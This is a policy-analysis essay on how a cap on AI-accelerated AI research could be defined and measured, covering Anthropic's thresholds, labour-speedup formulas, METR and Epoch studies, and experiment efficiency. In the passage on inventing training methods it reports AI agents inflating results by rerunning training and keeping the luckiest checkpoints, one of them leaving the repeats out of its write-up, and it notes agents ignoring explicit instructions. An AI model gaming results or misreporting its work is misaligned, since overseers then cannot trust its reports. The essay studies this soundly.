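Progress comes in bursts, so the length of the measurement period can decide whether a company is over the limit. Suppose a company progresses at its baseline rate for nine months and then at three times that rate for three months. Its multiplier is 3 over the last quarter but only 1.5 over the year. If it kept up the faster rate, it would not exceed a cap of 2 on the yearly average until several months later.

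Short periods have the opposite problem. Lab A from the earlier comparison releases a model every six months at a multiplier of 1. If its progress were measured monthly, it would appear to move at six times the baseline rate in the month of a release and not at all in the other five.

Anthropic requires the fastest extended rate in its past baseline to have lasted at least three model generations, so a brief burst of speed cannot raise the baseline. But calendar time is a safer unit for a speed limit, because generations get shorter as research speeds up. Three generations take eighteen months at two a year, and only six months at six a year.

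The policy does not set a similar minimum for the doubling itself. Anthropic defines the doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year, but it can also act before the year ends, based on the rate it expects.

### Observed or expected progress

Anthropic used this option on November 10, 2026, when it amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to state that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

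The case for counting expectations is that benchmarks show faster progress across a series of models only after the research that produced those models is over. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw more of the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

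A cap could use forecasts and measurements for different purposes. An expected breach would be a good reason to require precautions or closer inspection, as long as the company gave its forecast to a regulator who could later compare it with the results. Penalties should depend on measured progress.

Measurements of progress can be ambiguous too. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

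People who knew this evidence well still disagreed about the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed it. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's later public assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

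More precise wording would not have removed all of this disagreement, because the measurements are uncertain. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under a cap of 2, the company complies if compliance is judged by the central estimate, but it is in breach if it must show that the upper end of the interval is below the cap. A rule therefore has to specify which test applies as well as the cap.

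### Caused by what

If the rule has no condition about causes, a company could break the cap by buying chips. In Anthropic's example, computing power might grow 27-fold in a year while algorithms improved threefold as usual. Effective compute would then grow 81-fold, double the baseline rate, without any help from AI. A limit on AI's contribution should exclude this case, though someone who wants to slow AI progress in general may be happy to include it.

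METR's assessment provides a real case in which the cause matters. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Take the overall speedup as exactly 2. The extra progress is then one baseline year per year, of which AI contributes 0.8 and other factors 0.2. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so:

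progress multiplier = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

This case would meet Anthropic's condition about causes, because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling. It would not meet a rule that required AI alone to double the rate of progress.

The standard of proof also matters. Anthropic needs only to find it "plausible" that automation is responsible. That low bar is sensible for a warning sign, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed one. Under a cap with penalties, a company would have a strong incentive to credit its new staff or a lucky discovery instead. To counter this, the rule could presume that AI caused any doubling unless the company can show otherwise.

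Anthropic's last condition, about further acceleration, has become stricter. Version 3.1 required only that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. A cap does not need such a condition, because if a multiplier of 2 leaves people too little time to prepare, it does so whether or not it later rises to 3.

### Other companies and the law

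OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks with different definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in two ways. One was an AI agent better than human research scientists. The other was a model that caused a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace was a step like the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks.

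A fifth of the time means a multiplier of 5, and the gap between that and Anthropic's 2 is larger than it sounds. At the growth rates in Anthropic's example, a full year at a multiplier of 5 would increase effective compute about 59,000-fold (9 to the fifth power), compared with 81-fold at a multiplier of 2. If computing power kept growing threefold, the software multiplier would have to be 9 to reach that pace.

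OpenAI's lower level, "High", was closer to a labour speedup. A model reached it if its help was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher, as of 2024, a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic ruled out this kind of measure in version 3.1.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set a level for models that people had used to speed up AI development so much that progress substantially exceeded historical rates. It did not give a number or specify which historical period to use.

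| Framework | Progress in what | Baseline | Period | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | AI progress, not further defined | 2018 to 2024 | one year | 2 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | aggregate capabilities | the higher of two rates without significant AI help | one year, observed or expected | 2 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level (April 2025) | one generation of models | 2024 | several months | 5 |
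| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress, not further defined | historical rates | none given | none given |

Companies can also rewrite these texts whenever they like. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and its July change to the baseline made the threshold harder to reach. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic's November announcement is some evidence against this, since the company declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly reached it.

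A law would be harder to rewrite than a company's own framework. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But turning a company's threshold into a legal speed limit would be a large step. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Faster research does not meet that definition by itself. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for serious risks. It does not set a rate of progress, a baseline or a period, so a regulator would have to supply all three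 to enforce a cap.

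## Estimating the speedup from researchers' time

Even a clearly defined rule needs somebody to estimate whether a company is over the limit. One way is to list the tasks that make up AI research, record what share of researchers' time each one took before AI, measure how much faster each one is now, and combine these figures. This gives a labour speedup, which is only one input to the progress multiplier.

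### Combining the tasks

Suppose a research team worked 100 hours a week before it used AI. The table divides those hours among four kinds of work, using invented figures.

| Task | Hours before AI | Times faster with AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 20 | 1 | 20 |
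| Reading and meetings | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 52 |

The team can now do the same work in 52 hours, so its speedup is 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9. The method works for any number of tasks. Divide each task's old share of time by its speedup, add up the results, and divide 1 by the total. If AI speeds up some tasks by the same factor and leaves the rest alone, this becomes the usual form of Amdahl's law:

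speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster tasks took before AI, and s is how many times faster they are now. In the example, p is 0.6 and s is 5:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.12) ≈ 1.9

The speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, however large s becomes, because the other 40 hours remain. If the fast tasks became ten times faster instead of five, the speedup would rise only to about 2.2. Making the slow tasks one and a half times faster instead would raise it to about 2.6. The ceiling of 2.5 holds only as long as AI does not help with choosing experiments, reading or meetings.

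### Last year's work or today's

A simple weighted average of the same figures gives a much larger number:

(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4

Amdahl's law measures how much faster the team could do its old work, while the weighted average correctly measures how much longer today's work would take without AI, if the team still spends 60% of its time on the faster tasks. In 100 hours, the team would spend 60 hours on tasks that would take 300 hours without AI, and 40 hours on tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, all of that work would take 340 hours.

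As an estimate of how much more useful research the team does, 1.9 is usually too low and 3.4 too high. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that now take less time. In the higher one, every extra piece of code counts for the hours it would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have thought it worth those hours. The gain in value lies between the two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift*, also assuming that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value.

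The gain is between 1.9 and 3.4, depending on how well one kind of work can replace another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) lists the strength of bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. The gain is 1.9 if the bottleneck is as strong as possible, so that each unit of code is useful only with a fixed amount of other work. Economists often use a milder assumption, the Cobb-Douglas formula, under which extra code always helps, but by less and less. Under that formula, the team does best to keep its 60/40 split of time, and the value of its work rises by a factor of 5^0.6, or about 2.6.

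The most tempting mistake is to put today's time shares into Amdahl's law. If the team does only its old work, the faster tasks now take 12 of its 52 hours, or 23%. Someone who began logging this year might put that share into the formula:

1 ÷ (0.77 + 0.23 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.2

The result is far too low because AI has already shortened those 12 hours, and the formula shortens them again. The weighted average is the correct formula for today's shares, and it gives (0.23 × 5) + (0.77 × 1) ≈ 1.9. Under a cap, this mistake would favour the company, which could report a speedup of 1.2 when the true figure was 1.9.

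### How much of research is coding

Even the old shares of time are uncertain, mainly because people define coding differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several published figures for software developers. A study of 484 Microsoft developers put coding at 11% of the working week, while a broader definition that includes debugging and refactoring puts it above 60%. If AI makes coding five times faster, the overall speedup is 1.1 with the first share and more than 1.9 with the second. A rule should fix the list of tasks before anyone measures the time spent on them.

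The date of the figures also matters. In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging, 10% running tests and 17% in meetings. They already used AI, so these shares cannot be used as the shares before AI.

There is less evidence about AI researchers. Those interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that Anthropic's researchers spent 50% of their time coding before AI, because that was roughly the median of the figures that people he asked found reasonable.

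Kwa combines this guess with Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, their research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This exceeds the maximum of 2 under Amdahl's law when coding takes half the time, because researchers can change what they work on. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, so they must have changed the mix to produce eight times as much.

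The estimate of 2.8 uses the eightfold increase without correction. Kwa then makes a rough correction for AI writing more lines to do the same thing, based on METR's first trial, which reduces the increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, the gain for researchers is between about 1.8 and 2.1. His central guess is 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

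Kwa also shows that today's time shares would help explain the eightfold increase. Coding could be about 23 times faster, with researchers cutting it to 17% of their time, or only about five times faster, with researchers raising it to 83%. The estimated gain in research output is similar in both cases, but Anthropic would need a record of how people spend their time to know which is closer to the truth.

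### Timing tasks with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure how much faster AI makes a task is to randomize whether people may use AI for it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

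In the terms of Amdahl's law, s was about 0.84. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It also came from large projects that the developers knew extremely well, where AI could help least. But the design was strong because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look good by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

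METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported in February 2026 that the method no longer worked well. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These averages correspond to speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but METR thinks the true effect was probably larger.

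The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. A participant in the first trial also writes, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, of holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

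Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the estimated speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time from 38 hours to 18.2, a speedup of about 2.1. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speedup is only about 1.1. This bias grows as AI improves, so a company that relied on such a trial could appear to be safely under a cap just when its research was speeding up most.

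### Estimating the time from transcripts

Researchers can instead estimate how long AI users' work would have taken by hand, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng tried this in METR's transcript study (2026), using 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. Deng had a language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, leaving out time spent setting up the agents. She then compared each person's total with the time they had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

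On the tasks they did with Claude Code, the seven people saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13. Deng treats these figures as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the people had become. When she checked the language model against 34 human estimates, it was usually within a factor of two or three, but it tended to guess too high. People also choose to use Claude Code where they expect it to help. In Deng's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings is not four times as productive:

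(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 2.5

This is the weighted average again, correctly used with today's time shares.

Epoch AI adapted the method for 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had only the finished code and its descriptions, not transcripts, and asked three language models how long each change would have taken by hand. By these estimates, on 8% of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, that contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% of days a year earlier. But for the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI treats its results as an upper bound.

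### Work that nobody would have done by hand

These figures are only upper bounds, mainly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it is worth doing only because AI has made it quicker. For example, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps once an AI could produce a working one at the first attempt, which cut the work from months to minutes. He had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

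The weighted average can overstate the gain from such tasks without limit. Suppose the team in the table does its old work in 52 hours and spends one more hour having AI build a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Its speedup on today's work rises from 1.9 to 3.8 (200 ÷ 53), even if nobody uses the dashboard.

Such tasks seem to be common. One of Deng's colleagues would not have made three and a half of eight submitted code changes without AI. Those changes would have taken about 47% of the time needed to make all eight by hand.

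### Parallel agents and hidden checking

People increasingly run several agents at once, which makes it unclear what to time. Suppose an engineer starts three agents on three tasks that would each have taken two hours by hand, and all three finish an hour later. Timing each task from start to finish gives a total of three hours and a speedup of 2, while timing the engineer gives one hour and a speedup of 6.

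The engineer's time is the right measure for a labour speedup, as long as it includes every hour spent on the tasks. To measure this time, Deng counted each ten-minute window once, however many sessions were active. The person with the largest time savings in her study ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1.05 and 1.5. Deng could not tell whether the parallel work caused the savings, or how much the additional work was worth.

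Counting only the windows in which someone types would miss half an hour that a researcher spends reading an agent's code. Records can easily miss other time spent checking AI's work too. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that engineers may not think of this work as "testing" or "code review", so they leave it out when asked about those activities. If a colleague does the checking, the time appears in the colleague's hours instead.

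If the team in the table spent another 12 hours a week checking AI's work, its total would rise to 64 hours and its speedup would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Using AI can add much more work than this. In the pilot study *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), AI agents wrote all the content, but people logged roughly 80 hours and spent 52.5% of them building and running the system of agents.

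### What a company could log

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, using AI software to classify what is on their screens. Some categories cover ordinary research, such as writing code, designing and monitoring experiments, and analysing results. Others cover work that exists only because of AI, such as prompting an agent, reviewing its output or debugging its behaviour. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category. A large shift from the first group to the second would be strong evidence of automation.

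This would make much of the hidden checking visible. Becker and colleagues have already collected such detail by hand, labelling 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They found that developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. But software would still miss ideas that people have away from their desks, and employees may object to the surveillance. The share of time spent on each activity can also change because the company's priorities have changed.

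Time shares alone are not enough to estimate a speedup, since a team may spend less time coding because AI has made coding faster or because there is less code to write. The company also needs to know how long tasks would take without AI. It is better placed than METR to find out, because it can choose the tasks itself. It could draw a random sample of its planned work, then randomly choose which of those tasks staff must do without AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It also considered assigning people rather than tasks to the AI and no-AI groups, but expects even more people would refuse to take part.

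For each sampled task, the company should count the hours everyone spends before it accepts the result, including reviewers, plus any hours spent on later repairs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a commentary on economists' research into coding tools, uses Amdahl's law to explain why gains in writing code lead to smaller gains in finished software. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest checking random samples of AI-produced code and analyses for defects, and recording who reviewed the work and when the defects were found. A company could add the time spent fixing those defects to the original task's total.

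To deal with Cadillac tasks, managers could note before each project starts whether they would have approved it without AI. The company could then calculate the speedup with and without the projects they would not have approved. It should also preserve its best evidence of how people divided their time before AI, such as old calendars and project records, and use the same estimate of that division every year. Otherwise it could lower its reported speedup by revising the estimate.

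Logging only how much staff use AI would reveal little about the speedup, though it would be easier. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared five weeks of AI usage with the code changes submitted by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. It measured usage in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, they submitted only about 10% more changes. Among weeks with similar numbers of changes, heavy users used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as light users. Some of the difference may come from useful work that never becomes code, such as research and planning, but the logs did not record what the engineers were using AI for.

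## Estimating the multiplier from experiments and computing power

A labour speedup of 4 does not make AI improve four times as fast, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the company may not have more chips. Converting a labour speedup into a progress multiplier requires estimating how much the extra labour adds to progress when the supply of experiments has not grown with it.

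### From labour speedup to multiplier

Economists answer such questions with a production function, a formula that turns the amounts of several inputs into an amount of output. Here the output is software progress. One input is work, which covers everything that researchers and their AI tools do. The other is experiments, which for now means the computing power available to run them. If both have equal weight, the constant-elasticity formula is:

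software multiplier = (½ × W^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

W is the labour speedup. E is the company's computing power for experiments divided by what it would have had without AI help, so E is 1 if AI has not changed the supply. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable, and enough labour could make up for having no chips at all. The lower ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

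Take an exponent of −1, which makes work and experiments strong complements, and keep computing power fixed. Raising a number to the power −1 means dividing 1 by it, so a labour speedup of 4 gives:

software multiplier = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 4 + ½ ÷ 1) = 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6

This is Amdahl's law, with experiments as the half that never speeds up. Unlimited work would still leave a multiplier of 1 ÷ ½ = 2, which is the ceiling. If software makes up half of all AI progress and computing power grows as before, then:

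overall multiplier = (½ × 1.6) + (½ × 1) = 1.3

So the fourfold gain that Anthropic's median respondent reported in March might mean that AI progress was only 1.3 times as fast.

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and the software multiplier is the square root of W × E. A labour speedup of 4 then gives a software multiplier of 2 instead of 1.6 and an overall multiplier of 1.5, and there is no ceiling.

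| Labour speedup | Software multiplier, exponent −1 | Overall multiplier, exponent −1 | Software multiplier, Cobb-Douglas | Overall multiplier, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 10 | 5.5 |

A company with fixed computing power could never exceed an overall cap of 2 if the exponent is −1, but under Cobb-Douglas it would reach the cap at a labour speedup of 9. The two formulas barely differ at the speedups companies have had so far. Kwa's central guess of a 2.5 labour speedup for Anthropic gives an overall multiplier of 1.2 with an exponent of −1 and 1.3 under Cobb-Douglas, and nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell those apart. The company may be well over the cap by the time the difference is obvious.

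Equal weights are also only a convenient guess. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Speeding up labour by a factor of 4 then speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.1 if computing power is unchanged. Companies could help settle the weights by sharing their accounts. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that spends efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its weight, so the accounts would be good evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that one of the biggest unknowns is how AI companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and AI models.

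The labour speedup may have a ceiling of its own, because people still do some of the tasks. If tasks complement each other as strongly as work and experiments did above, the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts that ceiling at:

highest labour speedup = 1 ÷ (share of tasks people still do)²

If AI takes over half the tasks, the limit is 4, because those tasks no longer slow the work down and people have twice as much time for each of the others. The labour speedup of 100 in the table would require AI to do at least 90% of the tasks.

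### When the supply of chips changes

AI agents that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a company moves a quarter of its experimental chips to running AI agents, E falls to 0.75. With a labour speedup of 4 and an exponent of −1, the software multiplier then drops from 1.6 to about 1.26. An estimate that counts the agents' work but not the experiments they displace is therefore too high.

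Adding chips has a much larger effect. If E doubles while the labour speedup stays at 4, the software multiplier rises to 2.7, which is more than any amount of extra labour alone could produce.

METR's figures, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, implied an overall multiplier of about 1.7 at Anthropic. With an exponent of −1, equal weights and fixed computing power, the multiplier cannot exceed 1.5. Work may replace experiments more easily than that exponent allows, or AI may have made the experiments better. Tadepalli argues instead that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a company has a strong incentive to increase their chips in proportion. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If the total speedup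 is 2 and AI accounts for half of the extra progress, the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.

Whether those chips should count as AI's contribution is debatable. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the baseline leaves them out, but a company without AI help might never have wanted them. Excluding the chips will understate how much AI has changed the company's pace, while including them makes the rule partly a limit on buying chips. The choice makes the difference between 1.3 and 1.7 here, so the rule's drafters should settle it before anyone starts measuring.

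### Counting experiments

So far E has stood for computing power, but researchers need answers, and a chip can run for a week without producing one. Experiment throughput is the number of informative experiments a research group completes in a given time:

throughput = (computing power for experiments ÷ computing power per experiment) × share of experiments that inform a decision

The table shows three invented weeks for a research group.

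| | Before AI | AI runs many quick experiments | AI chooses experiments better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chip-hours per experiment | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Experiments completed | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Share that inform a decision | 30% | 6% | 50% |
| Informative experiments | 30 | 24 | 40 |

The group with the quick experiments runs four times as many as before but learns less than it did. The group that chooses its experiments better runs fewer than before but learns a third more. With a labour speedup of 4 and an exponent of −1, counting only informative experiments in E gives software multipliers of 1.3 for the first group and 2 for the second. Counting all experiments would give 4 and 1.3 and rank the groups in the wrong order.

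An experiment informs a decision if somebody acts differently because of the result. Dropping an idea counts, so a failed experiment can be as informative as a successful one. Before the run, the researcher or agent should record which decision depends on the experiment and what result would change that decision, because it is easy to find a use for almost any result afterwards. A regulator could then check a random sample of these records.

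The company should also report large and small experiments separately. One large training run may settle a question that a hundred small ones cannot, and a combined total will rise whenever researchers switch to smaller runs.

Waiting time helps show which input is scarce. The software that assigns jobs to chips usually records when someone submits an experiment, when it starts and when it ends. If experiments queue for days while every chip is busy, faster coding will mostly lengthen the queue. If chips sit idle until someone finishes the code, faster coding will speed up research much more. A queue that grows as the company uses more AI suggests that the company is nearing a ceiling like the one above. It may also mean that agents are submitting many useless experiments, which is another reason to record what each one was for.

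### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI uses computing power for experiments. It used eight AI research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time, which kept coding skill out of the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

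Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the standard for comparison. A model that needs 10 chip-hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has an efficiency of 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, efficiency doubled every fourteen months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

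Better choices make the same chips go further, so this efficiency belongs in the formula as part of E. If it applied to all of a company's experiments, and the labour speedup were 4, then with an exponent of −1:

software multiplier = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 4 + ½ ÷ 2.3) ≈ 2.9

The overall multiplier would be just under 2. Cobb-Douglas gives a software multiplier of 3.0 and an overall multiplier just over 2. The formulas nearly agree because they differ only when one input grows more than the other. The ceiling of 2 on the software multiplier is also less secure than it looked, since it holds only while researchers learn no more from each chip-hour than before.

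But 2.3 is probably too high for research inside a company, because the tasks had quick, reliable scores, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. If Opus 5.5's efficiency also fell by half, it would be 1.15, and the overall multiplier in the example would be 1.4.

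Jaffe and Sherburn also measured time on one chip. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't imply that half as many chips would be enough. A large company runs many experiments at once, and AI's advantage there could be larger or smaller. If researchers already included better experiments when they estimated their labour speedup, adding them again in the formula would count them twice.

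Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but the quality of their final results has improved more steadily. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final scores, regardless of how much computing the models used, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration. A company trying to go beyond what its experts could find may therefore gain less than the three-month trend suggests.

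The same experiments show that raw counts can be very misleading. In one variant, a single agent both designed and coded its experiments. It ran about three times as many training runs as the usual pair of agents, but its efficiency was 0.80 versus 0.84 for the pair, a difference well within the noise. Counting experiments is also difficult because Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

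Better AI might even run fewer experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use chips to find it out. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest error that chance variation allows.

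The trend also matters for whether acceleration could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and that each point has recently raised it by about 9%. They left the effect of choosing better experiments for later work. If AI directed every experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn's trend would add about another 15% per point to what a company gets from its experimental computing power.

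### Inventing a training method

Much of AI research consists of tuning and combining known techniques, and the models in TasteVal did well without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not produce one either, so 40 chip-hours may be too little compute to invent one.

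Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested directly for Epoch AI whether AI agents can invent new methods. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours, without internet access, and asked for a new way to train a model further after its initial training. For comparison, they used a recent method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

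Neither model's method came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of Sol's method that followed the task's rules achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. A count of completed experiments would have included all of these repeats as research. Repeating a run to measure chance variation, however, is good practice. The strongest human experts in TasteVal did this in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement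 smaller than the variation they had found. A log therefore needs to record why someone repeated a run as well as how often.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still did not fully match it, which suggests that carrying out a known idea can be difficult too. These results come from one problem and a handful of models, so the 15% is not a general measure of inventiveness. Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

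In other tests, AI was also weaker at the less structured parts of research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found large differences in how well models chose experiments and read noisy results, but none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents ignored explicit instructions about how much time to spend exploring and how often to seek a review.

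An estimate can allow for this by treating inventions separately. Suppose inventions account for a third of software progress, and AI does not speed them up but makes the rest three times as fast. The software multiplier is then (⅔ × 3) + (⅓ × 1), or about 2.3. Nobody has a good figure for inventions' share of progress, and it could change, because a company that can test small improvements easily may rely on them more.

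### How far extra work can stretch the same chips

The estimates differ most for AI that does nearly all the research. People who expect a large speedup often compare an ordinary AI company, which has a year to do its research, with an imaginary "slow corporation". The slow corporation has the same total computing power but only about a week, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than the ordinary company's median researcher. It would surely achieve much less. One guess is that the ordinary company could match the slow corporation's progress in a tenth of a year or less.

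An automated company with 50 times as many workers, each as good as the best people in the field and working 50 times as fast, would have roughly the same labour advantage over the ordinary company as the ordinary company had over the slow corporation. So if losing that much labour makes progress ten times slower, gaining it should make progress at least ten times faster. The person who made the guess above expects progress to be about twenty times faster.

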